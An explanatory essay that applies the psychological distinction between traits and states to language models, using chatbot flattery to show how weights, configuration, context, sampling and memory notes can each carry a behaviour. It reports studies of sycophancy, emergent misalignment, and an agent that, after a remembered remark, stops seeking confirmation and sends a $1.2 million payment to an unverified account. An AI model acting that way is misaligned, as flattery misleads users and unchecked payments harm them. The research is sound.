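# Traits and states in the behaviour of language models

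## Traits and states in psychology, and the parts of a language model

Personality psychologists distinguish traits from states. A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. A state is a temporary condition that affects behaviour, or one that changes with the situation. The distinction is also relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, if a chatbot begins to flatter its users by praising weak essays and agreeing with people who are plainly mistaken, the flattery could be a trait or a state.

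The company that runs the chatbot might retrain a model that has a lasting tendency to flatter, but if the flattery began with last week's change to the chatbot's instructions, reversing the change should stop it. Psychologists drew this distinction for people and spent decades arguing over whether people have broad traits at all. Much of what came out of that argument concerns measurement and applies to anything whose behaviour can be scored repeatedly.

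### "Generally" and "now"

The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which the American psychologist Charles Spielberger published with Gorsuch and Lushene in 1970, has separate questionnaires for trait anxiety and state anxiety. People report how they normally feel on the first and how they feel right now on the second, according to the Personality Project, a website on personality research. A person's two scores can differ. Someone who seldom worries may report a great deal of anxiety in a hospital waiting room, and a habitual worrier may report little on a calm afternoon. People with high trait anxiety have anxious spells more often and feel them more strongly.

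The questions used to measure traits and states can be nearly the same. Marvin Zuckerman published a list of adjectives for measuring anxiety in 1960 and found that the same adjectives worked for both. A tester only had to change the instructions from how people generally feel to how they feel now, or today. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Zuckerman (1980) claimed that the 1960 paper was the first to formulate the distinction clearly, and said that he and Spielberger later developed it.

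Traits in this sense can still change. Textbooks usually define them as "enduring dispositions", which Costa and McCrae take to distinguish traits from moods and other temporary states. They add that a trait is characteristic of an individual at a particular point in life, rather than of a situation, a season or a time of day. If a woman was timid at twenty and is bold at fifty, her timidity was still a trait, even though it didn't last, and her boldness is one now.

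### The person-situation debate

In 1968 Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, which attacked the idea that people carry broad traits from one situation into the next. Everyone talks less in a seminar than at a party, so a drop in talking shows nothing about traits. But if talkativeness is a broad trait, the people who talk most at the party should also talk most in the seminar. Mischel tested for this kind of consistency, which researchers measure by correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores in one setting perfectly predict scores in the other, and 0 would mean that they don't help predict them.

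Mischel reviewed studies that had compared people's behaviour across situations, including Hartshorne and May's work on moral character in the 1920s, and found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4. Fleeson (2004) explains in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that this means the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative people in a seminar. The psychologists on Mischel's side, who came to be known as situationists, concluded that the immediate situation mostly determines how people behave. They thought psychologists should study how people perceive and react to situations instead of sorting people by trait.

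Some psychologists took a middle position called interactionism. They agreed that behaviour depends first on the situation, but saw personality in how people differ in their reactions to it. For example, one student may always grow quiet in front of a professor, while another always grows loud. People who know the two students can predict these reactions, even though neither student is quiet or loud in general.

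Defenders of traits had two replies. The first was that a correlation of .4 is not small by the standards of the field. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated correlations from well-known experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, and these were also around .4. A correlation of that size is therefore no reason to dismiss traits in favour of situations.

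The other reply, from Seymour Epstein in 1979, has lasted better. Epstein proposed that people differ in the central point around which their behaviour varies. That point is hard to judge from a single occasion but can be estimated well by averaging over many. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook account, explains that averaging works because a person is a little more assertive than usual in some situations and a little less in others, and these departures tend to cancel out.

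Test theorists have a formula for how fast this happens, which they call the Spearman-Brown formula. If scores from two single occasions correlate at *r*, then averages over *k* occasions should correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* at .3, averages over five occasions correlate at about .68 and averages over twenty at about .90. The same people can therefore show both Mischel's low correlations and highly stable averages. The formula assumes that the occasions are interchangeable and that departures on different occasions are unrelated. These assumptions hold only roughly in daily life.

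Fleeson tested both claims on the same data in a 2001 study. In studies like this, participants carry a handheld device for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Each participant then has a distribution for each trait, which is a count of how often he or she acted at each level.

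Fleeson found that the distributions were wide by two standards. People's behaviour varied about as much as their emotions, which most of us think of as coming and going. A typical person's behaviour also varied more from occasion to occasion than people's averages differed from each other.

Fleeson then divided the data into weeks and averaged each person's ratings within each week. Each person's average changed little from week to week, and people's relative positions in one week correlated with those in another at around .9, which he ranks among the highest correlations in psychology. He concluded that both camps had been right, since traits are very useful for predicting how a person will act over several weeks but not for predicting what they will do at a given moment.

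That verdict is well supported, with two reservations. The participants rated themselves, and people who describe themselves with adjectives may report more variation than an onlooker would see. The stable averages also don't show what makes them stable. Someone who has the same job, family and friends in both weeks meets much the same situations, so a situationist can attribute part of the .9 to the situations rather than the person. Because Fleeson's participants went about their ordinary lives, the design cannot separate the two explanations. Testers of language models have an advantage here, since they can give exactly the same situations to one model twice, or to two models.

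In the debate, people's traits looked so weak because researchers measured behaviour on single occasions. A screenshot of one answer from the flattering chatbot also records a single occasion, so it is poor evidence of the chatbot's traits.

### A trait as a distribution of states

Behaviour varies widely around a steady centre, and *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) builds that variation into the definition of a trait by treating its descriptive side as a distribution of states. A personality state has the same content as the matching trait (the same kinds of feeling, thought and action) but lasts for a shorter time. An extravert sometimes acts extraverted and sometimes withdrawn, but the distribution of these states has a high centre. Introverts also act in both ways. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?*, which draws on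 the theory, reports Fleeson's finding that everyone eventually shows the whole range.

A distribution has a spread as well as a centre. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a diary study, treats a trait as including both a person's mean level and their variability. Fleeson had found in 2001 that people differ reliably in how variable they are.

The spread of scores matters for a chatbot. Suppose testers score a thousand conversations for flattery from 1 to 7, and two chatbots both average 3. One nearly always scores between 2 and 4, so its users get a little too much praise. The other scores 2 in 80 per cent of its conversations and 7 in the remaining 20 per cent, where it tells people that their worst ideas are brilliant. Most companies would worry far more about the second chatbot.

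Because describing a distribution does not explain it, Fleeson and Jayawickreme also give a trait an explanatory part. This consists of what they call social-cognitive mechanisms, such as the goals a person pursues or the way they interpret a remark. The descriptive and explanatory parts together form the "whole trait". The descriptive part has stronger support. For the five broad traits, averages of momentary reports agree closely with ordinary trait questionnaires, though psychologists still dispute what these averages measure. The mechanisms are harder to observe, at least in people.

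### The latent state-trait equation

Whole trait theory gives a picture of what a trait is. To get from a set of scores to an estimate of one, a researcher needs a model of how each score comes about. Rolf Steyer and his colleagues supplied it in latent state-trait theory, which they presented in *Latent state-trait theory and research in personality and individual differences* (1999) and in earlier papers. "Latent" means that nobody observes the trait or the state directly, and that researchers infer both from scores. The core of the theory is one line:

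observed score = trait + effect of the occasion + error

In the symbols of *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*, this is

Y = ξ + ζ + ε,

where each term carries two indices, one for the measure (a questionnaire item, say, or a heart rate) and one for the moment of measurement.

*Y* is the score that the researcher writes down. The trait, ξ, is the score one would expect from this person, averaging over the situations in which he or she might be. The effect of the occasion, ζ, is the amount by which the expected score in the present situation departs from the trait. Whatever is left over is error, ε: a misread question, a slip of the pencil, a rater's bad guess. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* writes the definitions as conditional expectations, with *P* for the person and *S* for the situation:

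- trait: ξ = E(*Y* | *P*)
- state: τ = E(*Y* | *P*, *S*)
- effect of the occasion: ζ = τ − ξ
- error: ε = *Y* − τ

For example, Anna fills in an anxiety questionnaire on the morning of an exam and scores 49. Her expected score across all the situations she might be in is 40. If she could live through this same morning many times, filling in the questionnaire each time, her average would be 52. Her score of 49 is therefore the sum of her trait (40), the effect of the occasion (+12) and an error (−3), perhaps because she skipped an item about sweating. In practice, researchers don't know the 40 or the 52 and have to estimate them from repeated measurements.

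The definitions imply that the errors and the effects of the occasion both average to zero, so the average score over enough varied occasions approaches the trait. Epstein in effect made this point in his reply to Mischel. The definitions also imply that the trait is uncorrelated with either, which lets a researcher divide the variance in scores among the trait, the occasion and the errors.

In the theory, Anna's state on the exam morning is 52, which includes her trait. Bader, Columbus and colleagues define a state the same way in *Developing, evaluating, and interpreting personality state measures*, as a person's expected score in a specific situation, which can be split into a trait and a remainder that belongs to the situation. In ordinary speech, "state" means only the passing condition, which here is the remainder, +12. Specifying which of the two numbers is meant resolves most confusion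 over whether a high score reflects a state.

The theory grew out of classical test theory, an older and simpler theory in which a score is a true value plus error. *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* describes how measuring repeatedly over time lets researchers divide the true value into a part that stays with the person and a part that comes with the situation. Anna's 52 is a true value in the classical sense, but from a single sitting a classical tester could not know that 12 points of it were due to the exam.

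In *A Theory of States and Traits—Revised*, Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015) rebuilt the definitions around four facts. Observations are fallible, so the equation has an error term. Every observation happens in a situation, so the equation also has a term for the occasion. Every observation uses a particular method, so a trait score is primarily specific to that method, and anxiety measured by questionnaire may differ from anxiety measured by heart rate. Finally, every person has a past, so they replaced the person in the definitions with a "person-at-time-t", whose trait is the expected score given that person's experience up to that moment. Traits can then change over a lifetime without contradicting the mathematics, which is consistent with Costa and McCrae's wording.

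*Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* explains that, when researchers have neither chosen nor recorded the situations, the term for the occasion combines the effect a situation has on everybody with the reaction peculiar to one person. Exams make most people anxious, and the term includes both that general effect and the extra panic of a student who is calm everywhere except in exams, even though she may panic at every exam of her life. Interactionists would call such a reaction part of her personality. A chatbot that flatters only people who sound upset would raise the same difficulty, because its scores would look like effects of the occasion even though the reaction might be as lasting as anything else about it.

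Computer scientists have already applied the equation to text written by people rather than by language models. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, three from each user and each in a different forum, and scored them on 26 psychological scales with help from a language model. They attribute 72 to 74 per cent of the variation to states, but this share includes some error because they estimated the effect of the occasion and the error together.

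### A difference of degree

No obvious length of time separates a trait from a state, and some psychologists have therefore doubted the distinction. Bem Allen and Charles Potkay argued in 1981 that the line between the two is arbitrary. The adjective lists support their view. Zuckerman noticed that he could word his instructions to measure a trait, a state, or something in between, such as a person's level over a day, a week or a month. Different studies have since measured states over the present moment, the past few hours, the past day or the past week. A week of low spirits might therefore count as a long state or a short trait, depending on the questionnaire.

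William Chaplin, Oliver John and Lewis Goldberg reached a milder conclusion in 1988. They treated traits and states as categories with clear central cases and many conditions in between, like "tall" and "short". A clear trait is stable, lasts long and has its cause inside the person, while a clear state is brief and has its cause in outside circumstances. More recently, *The brain represents people as the mental states they habitually experience* found that traits and sums of states both account for how people perceive others, and left open whether the two differ in kind or in quantity.

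One reply is that latent state-trait theory does not need a boundary between traits and states. Steyer and colleagues treat every anxiety score as having a trait component and an occasion component, and ask how large each one is. Researchers still have to choose the period and the range of situations to average over, and a trait score means little until they have stated both. For example, "this chatbot has flattered in coding, medical and personal conversations since its release in March" is more precise than "this chatbot flatters".

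Chaplin, John and Goldberg also reply on practical grounds that people use trait words to predict behaviour from past behaviour, and state words to identify behaviour they could change by changing the situation. A difference of degree is enough for both purposes. A doctor treats chronic and acute pain differently without believing that nature has fixed the number of weeks that separates them.

### The parts of a language model

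Psychologists can only infer which of a person's characteristics are lasting and which are temporary, because the two are not stored separately. In a language model they are partly separate, and engineers can inspect, copy or replace the model's main parts one at a time.

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It does this using its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers. Training sets the weights, and they are the same in every conversation with a given version of the model.

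The context is the text the model receives for each answer. It includes the user's latest message, the conversation so far, and any documents or stored notes that the surrounding software inserts. The weights store no record of a conversation, so the model can use information from an earlier conversation only if the context includes it.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running the chatbot places at the start of the context, usually hidden from the user. It might give the chatbot a name, restrict it to questions about a bank's products, or tell it to be warm and encouraging.

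In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again for the next token, until the answer is complete. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. Suppose a reply can start with only two tokens, one that opens a compliment (60 per cent probability) and one that opens a criticism (40 per cent). At a temperature of 1, the chatbot opens with criticism in about 40 replies out of 100. With the same weights and question but a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the figure falls to about 31.

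Activations are the internal numbers that a model computes, layer by layer and token by token, as it turns the context into probabilities. They depend on both the weights and the context. Researchers can record or change them while the model runs, which lets them observe mechanisms in a way that whole trait theorists cannot in people.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, after the long first training on a large body of text. It changes the weights, so it can change the model's behaviour in every later conversation. Companies use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

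Engineers deploy the weights inside a configuration, which is everything they set around the weights. It consists of the system prompt, the sampling settings, the serving software that runs the model and, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the setting for how much reasoning to write.

The chatbot that has begun to flatter could be doing so because of any of these. The company may have fine-tuned it on answers that users rated highly, and users may rate praise highly. Someone may have added "be encouraging" to the system prompt without changing the weights. A user may have filled the context with forty messages asking for reassurance. Or the sampling step may have produced a compliment by chance, and the chatbot might criticize if the user asked again.

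## Deciding what the trait belongs to when nothing is remembered between conversations

Suppose a user shows the flattering chatbot a business plan with no prices and no likely customers, and it calls the plan brilliant. This praise can come from the weights, the configuration, the context, or random sampling. An engineer can tell these apart by changing one at a time and checking whether the praise comes back.

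### One reply, four carriers

The easiest check is to send exactly the same text to the same chatbot a hundred times. If 97 of the replies criticize the plan and three praise it, Maya got an unlikely reply. Chance explains only why she received one of the three, while the 3 per cent rate comes from the other carriers. At that rate, a chatbot that reads a million plans a day would give 30,000 flattering replies.

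If most of the hundred replies praise the plan, the engineer can paste the plan into an empty conversation. If the criticism returns, something earlier in Maya's conversation produced the praise, perhaps her repeated requests for reassurance. The flattery then belongs to the context, and a user who submits the same plan without that history gets an honest answer.

If the praise continues in an empty conversation, the engineer can remove the system prompt and restore the old sampling and reasoning settings, one by one. If the model starts criticising again after one of these steps, the flattery belongs to the configuration. Everyone who uses this chatbot will have encountered it, but people using another product built on the same weights will not.

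If the praise persists through all of these changes, it comes from the weights. It should then appear in every product that runs on this version of the model, and it should change when a different version is loaded under the same conditions.

The model receives the system prompt as text like any other, so separating configuration from context requires a rule. A useful one is that whatever all users of a deployment share is configuration, and whatever is specific to one user or conversation is context. A paragraph describing Maya is therefore context, even if the software places it in the system prompt.

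In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) applied one measure of flattery to several of these carriers. They generated 3,298 messages in which a user makes a claim, and labelled how well founded each claim was. A reply counted as sycophantic (flattering or unduly agreeable) only if it failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. When the models had no information about the user, the rate of sycophantic replies ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent across 14 models. Most of that gap presumably comes from differences in the models' weights.

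They also trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an automated judge to reward its answers. When the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the trained model agreed inappropriately 39.88 per cent of the time, compared with 36.93 per cent when the instructions favoured the opposite values. They had picked twenty values that seemed likely to produce this effect, and values picked at random moved the rate in both directions.

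Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of flattery by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else changed it little. The users were synthetic, so these figures don't estimate how often real people encounter flattery.

The models also differed widely around this average. The matching profile added 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. This kind of flattery needs both a profile and a model that reacts to profiles. Interactionists would treat the readiness to react as a trait, which here is in the model's weights.

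### Weights, running instance or persona

Before anyone can measure a chatbot's traits, they have to decide what the traits belong to. An early formal answer came from Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, who defined traits purely by behaviour and left the model's internal states out of it. Their definition starts with a measure, *m*, which turns a set of contexts and responses into a score:

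*m*(⟨(*c*₁, *r*₁), …, (*c*ₙ, *r*ₙ)⟩) = *s*

The contexts *c* come from a chosen distribution, such as a set of test questions, and the model generates each response *r* with probability *p*(*r* | *c*). Repeating the test gives a distribution of scores. The smaller the average squared distance between these scores and *s*, the more consistently the model shows the trait *s*. The definition requires consistency because a model that answers at random could reach almost any score once by luck.

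The condition is less reliable than it seems, because its result depends on how many answers go into each score. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of flattering the user in each answer, and testers record the percentage of flattering answers. With 100 answers per score, the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 10,000 answers, the standard deviation is half a point, so the model looks very consistent even though each answer is random. Testers also need to measure how much the model's behaviour varies between single conversations.

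Ward and colleagues also asked whether a trait stays stable during a conversation. They called a trait stationary if earlier exchanges don't affect its distribution, and reflective if the model mirrors its own earlier behaviour. They filled the context with ten question-and-answer pairs of varying harmfulness and then tested the model on new questions. GPT-4 was about equally harmless whatever came before, while the older model davinci copied the behaviour in its context. But GPT-4 became less truthful after long runs of untruthful answers. These models are several generations old, but the finding that one model can have both a stationary trait and a reflective one still matters for measurement.

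In this framework, a trait belongs to a model together with a range of contexts. Philosophers have since proposed other candidates while discussing the harder question of what to count as a single mind in a language model, if there are any minds there at all. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews them. The same candidates apply to traits, although a trait requires much less than a mind does.

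The simplest candidate is the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights. David Chalmers rejects it for three reasons: a model is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation as a participant would, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts everything a model does.

These objections are much weaker if the trait belongs to the weights. Engineers deploy concrete copies of the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, as the bearer of a lasting tendency should. The complaint that models behave inconsistently is close to Mischel's complaint about people, and treating a trait as a distribution of states answers both.

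Another candidate is a running instance of the model. Most of the philosophers prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. They don't tie the instance to a particular piece of hardware because one conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and one processor can handle many conversations at once. Chalmers favours a similar candidate, the thread, which continues even if the company switches models halfway through the conversation.

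Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance by pointing to what a model computes as it writes. Asked to rhyme with "grab it", Claude had activations representing "rabbit" before it began the line, and these steered the words that followed. If another model took over mid-line, it would receive the words already written but would have to compute its own plan, and it might end on "habit".

The remaining candidate is the persona, a stable character that the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. Part of the evidence for it is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The model seems to have switched character rather than learned one bad habit. On the model-persona view, introduced by Beckmann and Butlin, the trait belongs to the set of mechanisms in a model that produce one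 persona, wherever that persona appears. On their instance-persona view, the trait belongs only to the stretch of a conversation in which the persona is active.

The model-persona view requires personas to have real boundaries, so that testers can recognize the same persona in two conversations. The evidence for such boundaries is partial and comes largely from a few small models. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether to choose the virtual instance or one of their two persona views.

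The meaning of a thousand scored conversations depends on what the trait belongs to. If it belongs to the weights, all the conversations are observations of one individual, and their average score estimates that individual's trait. If it belongs to each running instance, every conversation provides one observation of a different individual, and a tester who wants to know any of them better has to ask more questions within the same conversation.

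If traits belong to personas, the tester first has to establish which persona was active. A chatbot that usually flatters mildly but sometimes extravagantly might have one highly variable trait, or it might have two personas that each flatter at a fairly steady level. In the second case, the overall average describes neither persona.

A company that has to repair a chatbot does best to start by attributing the trait to the weights, tested in a stated configuration, because it can replace the weights and all its users share them. If the scores fall into separate clusters, the company can refine this by attributing traits to personas. This choice doesn't depend on whether philosophers conclude that the weights, the conversation, or neither has a mind.

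### How far the comparison with a person holds

A person who leaves an exam upset may still be upset at lunch with a friend who knows nothing about the exam, but a model without memory carries nothing from one conversation to the next. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) lists this statelessness, random sampling and sensitivity to small changes of wording among the features that make it hard to treat an agent built on a language model as one continuing thing.

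Some measurements are easier when a model remembers nothing between conversations. When a person is irritable on Monday and again on Tuesday, the cause could be temperament or a mood that has lasted two days. When a model without memory flatters in two unconnected conversations, no mood can have carried over. The cause must be either something the conversations share, such as the weights, the configuration or similar requests, or coincidence. The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that departures from the average on different occasions are unrelated, which is closer to being true of these models than of people.

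The comparison with mood holds better within a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin studied a conversation in which a model, Qwen 3 32B, had drifted into describing itself as conscious. They edited the stored activations from its earlier replies to move them back towards the usual assistant character, but left the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model called itself a language model every time. Because the text was the same, something other than the words must have carried over from the earlier replies. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, and the influence is limited, since a conversation's earlier position relative to the assistant character predicts its next one poorly.

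People are also in one place at a time. Anna has one level of anxiety on the morning of her exam, but a popular model may be running in thousands of conversations at once, flattering in some and criticizing in others. We can say what state the model is in only if we specify the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin compare the model's copies to those of an uploaded engineer in the television series *Pantheon*, whose captors run many instances of him in parallel. The instances have the same skills and temperament, but none knows what the others are doing.

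Adult personality also usually shifts over years, while a company can replace a model's weights overnight and keep the product's name. The nearest human case is Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod passed through his skull. Acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", though most people would say that one man lived through the accident. Gage kept his memories and his body, whereas a chatbot with new weights may keep only its name and system prompt. Testers should therefore attribute a trait to a dated version of the model. Steyer and colleagues similarly attributed human traits to a person at a particular time.

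A model can have a lasting tendency even if no experience continues in it between conversations, because a tendency can exist while nothing is happening. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. A glass sitting untouched on a shelf is fragile because its structure would make it break if something struck it. Similarly, a stored set of weights can be disposed to flatter while nobody is using it, provided that it would produce flattering replies if run on suitable messages.

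A glass packed in foam may survive a fall, and philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility without removing it. An instruction to "point out every weakness" can mask a model's tendency to flatter in much the same way. Unlike a glass, which can be dropped without packing, a model always runs with some sampling settings and some context. Testers therefore can't observe the tendency of the weights alone, so they have to state the configuration they used.

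The reply about the glass helps explain how a trait can persist between conversations, but it does little to show that a mind does. Beckmann and Butlin count the lack of any psychological connection between conversations as the main objection to the model-persona view. A shared disposition doesn't supply that connection, just as being equally fragile doesn't make two glasses from the same mould one glass.

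### When software keeps notes between conversations

Many chatbots now have a memory feature, which extracts short notes from a conversation and inserts relevant ones into later conversations, so an effect of context can recur for months. Maya tells the chatbot in March that she needs encouragement, and the software stores "prefers encouragement". In June the chatbot gives her accounts the same praise it gave her business plan. The flattery looks to her like a trait of the chatbot, but users without the note don't see it.

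In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly such notes can influence a model. They generated conversations in which a user voices a mistaken belief, then gave the model a question on which that belief leads to a wrong answer. They measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly with no context but answered wrongly, in agreement with the user's belief, once it had the earlier material.

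GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7 per cent of moral questions when it had the whole earlier conversation in its context, and on 41.2 per cent when it received only notes from a memory system called Mem0. Those notes averaged just 47 tokens. With notes from two other systems, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3 and 18.1 per cent. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1 per cent with the full conversation to at most 3.7 per cent with notes.

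Bensal and colleagues blame the extraction step, which tends to keep what the user claimed and drop the assistant's correction. In a further test on the moral questions, Mem0's rate hardly changed between conversations where the assistant had argued with the user (42.1 per cent) and those where it had supported them (43.7 per cent). It fell to 6.9 per cent when the user had accepted the correction. Accurate notes also changed answers, turning 72 to 87 per cent of wrong moral answers into right ones. The model seems to rely heavily on whatever the notes contain, with flattery as one result. The researchers built every conversation around the misconception they later tested, so the 41.2 per cent rate applies when a relevant false note exists, and everyday rates should be lower.

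The same thing can happen when the later question doesn't encourage agreement. In *PersistBench* (2026), the stored notes contain strong beliefs or claims to expertise. Models repeated the biases in these notes even though the questions were objective and applied no pressure.

Results from real users are more mixed. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and then tested several models with the users' chat histories. On questions of personal advice, memory profiles drawn from the histories raised undue agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when its context contained the users' conversations, but not when it contained their profiles.

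Jain and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may depend on the interaction instead of being a fixed property of a model. Their results are better evidence that sycophancy depends on the interaction than that it isn't a fixed property, because how readily a model reacts to profiles may itself be fixed.

Long-running agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, often write their own notes. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes how notes from harmless sessions can lead to harm in later ones. This can happen without an attack, when the agent turns a remark that suited one occasion into a standing instruction. In one example, a user who has failed an exam asks for kindness, and the agent records a general rule about empathy and later endorses an incorrect solution. In another, a user tells the agent during a clean-up that it needn't check with them, and the agent notes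 that it shouldn't ask for confirmation. It later sends a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account.

Notes can also outlast an attempted repair. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent a self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it build up memories under that description, and then restored the original cautious one. A judge model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The rating was 2.0 for an agent that had never changed, 7.0 for the changed agent, and 5.4 after the original description returned. About two-thirds of the shift therefore remained:

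(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The test used one model and five tasks, so the exact fraction means little, but the mechanism is fairly clear. Restoring the description repaired the configuration but left the altered context in place. If the engineers had also deleted the memories, the model would have received the same input as the unchanged agent, and any remaining difference would have been due to chance.

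Shortening the context is a less reliable way to reset a model's behaviour than deleting it. When a coding session grows too long, the software may compact it by replacing the transcript with a summary. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 169 such events in 57 sessions to test whether compaction returned models to their usual assistant character. The average change was −0.03, within the 0.08 margin that the researchers had set in advance as no meaningful difference. A summary evidently keeps enough of a session to preserve its effect on behaviour.

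With memory, therefore, a trait may also belong to the weights together with one user's notes. Averaging over many of Maya's conversations no longer removes the effect of her context, because they all include the same note. Averaging over all users can hide that effect. Suppose the chatbot flatters in 10 per cent of conversations without a note like Maya's and in 50 per cent with one, and that 2 per cent of users have one. If all users talk to it equally often, the overall rate is 10.8 per cent, so the company sees almost nothing unusual even though the chatbot flatters Maya in half of her conversations.

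To tell whether a trait belongs to the model's weights or to the user's notes, testers can put the same question to the model with the user's notes, without any notes, and with another user's notes. Scores for stability over time are harder to use for this purpose. Perrier and Bennett propose a persistence score that compares an agent's descriptions of itself and its goals from one session to the next, starting each session afresh or from saved memory. The score divides each difference by the largest difference observed, so with only two sessions almost any change, however slight, gives a score near zero. It also relies on what a model writes about itself, a weakness it shares with personality questionnaires. An agent whose notes stay the same might also score well even if its weights had no stable tendency.

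### Where a behaviour sits and when it began

Reports of bad behaviour often treat which carrier produces the behaviour and when it began as one question. A chronic tendency has been present since the model's release, while an acute regression is a worsening that began at a change that can be dated. Every carrier except chance can produce either, so a chronic tendency isn't necessarily in the weights, nor is an acute regression necessarily a passing fault in the settings.

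| Carrier | Present since release | Began at a datable change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training for the first version rewarded praise | A new version, released on Tuesday, praises more |
| Configuration | The launch system prompt included "be encouraging" | Someone added that line last week, or an update to the serving software altered the sampling |
| Context | Long requests for reassurance have always drawn praise | The software stored a note about one user in June |
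| Chance | Three replies in a hundred flatter, as they always have | None: if the rate has changed, another carrier changed it |

A sudden regression in a model's weights is the trait people most easily mistake for a passing state. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o after an episode of sycophancy, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite. Users saw the problem start suddenly, but a change in the weights doesn't wear off like a mood. It affects every conversation until the company replaces the weights. Gage's injury was also sudden, and his friends didn't expect its effects to pass within days.

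The training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how a gradual change in the weights can look sudden to users. The gap between models trained to emphasize agreeable values and those trained to suppress them grew from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps of training to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. If a company trained a commercial chatbot this way and released only the last version, users would see the whole increase at once.

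The opposite mistake is to retrain a model because it has flattered users since its launch, when the cause is a line that has been in the system prompt all along and would take a minute to delete. Knowing when a behaviour began helps engineers narrow down the possible causes, because they can look up what else changed that day. But they can only tell which carrier matters, such as the model or the system prompt, by swapping one at a time.

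Some cases fill two cells of the table. Suppose a chatbot's weights have given it a tendency to flatter since release, but its system prompt has always told it to list the weaknesses in any plan. Someone removes that instruction, and users complain of flattery the same day. The regression is acute and lies in the configuration, but it exposed a chronic tendency in the weights. Restoring the instruction would end the complaints, but the flattery could appear in any other product that uses the same weights without that instruction.

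## Choosing between personality questionnaires and observed behaviour

A tester can measure a chatbot's flattery by asking it about itself, or by giving it chances to flatter and scoring what it does. Most researchers who study the "personality" of language models have used the first method. They give the model a questionnaire written for people, usually one covering the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Fleeson's participants rated a similar five, with emotional stability in place of its opposite, neuroticism.

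Questionnaires are easy to score because the model replies with a single digit rather than an essay that someone has to judge. But a company needs to know what its chatbot will do when a user submits a business plan, so a questionnaire score is only useful if it predicts this behaviour.

### Two items for one trait

Of the Big Five traits, agreeableness is the closest to flattery. The Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire with 44 statements, measures it partly with "Is helpful and unselfish with others". The tester asks the model to rate its agreement with the statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the score, so a 5 for "Starts quarrels with others" counts as a 1.

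In one behavioural item, the tester gives the model a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer and records its choice. The tester then repeats the dilemma, this time adding beforehand that the user favours the other choice, and checks whether the model switches. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted this task from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments and used the rate of switching as a measure of sycophancy. Agreeable people tend to conform more, so if a questionnaire on agreeableness and this task measure the same trait in models, models that score higher on the questionnaire should switch more often.

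### Self-reports compared with behaviour

Han and colleagues looked for links between questionnaire scores and behaviour in 12 models fine-tuned to follow instructions, from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then did tasks measuring risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and two kinds of honesty. Each test was run 27 times, with different system prompts and temperatures. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

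Larger models did somewhat better. When Han and colleagues counted all the links, significant or not, the direction matched the human one in 64 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Only the Qwen3 result was clearly above chance.

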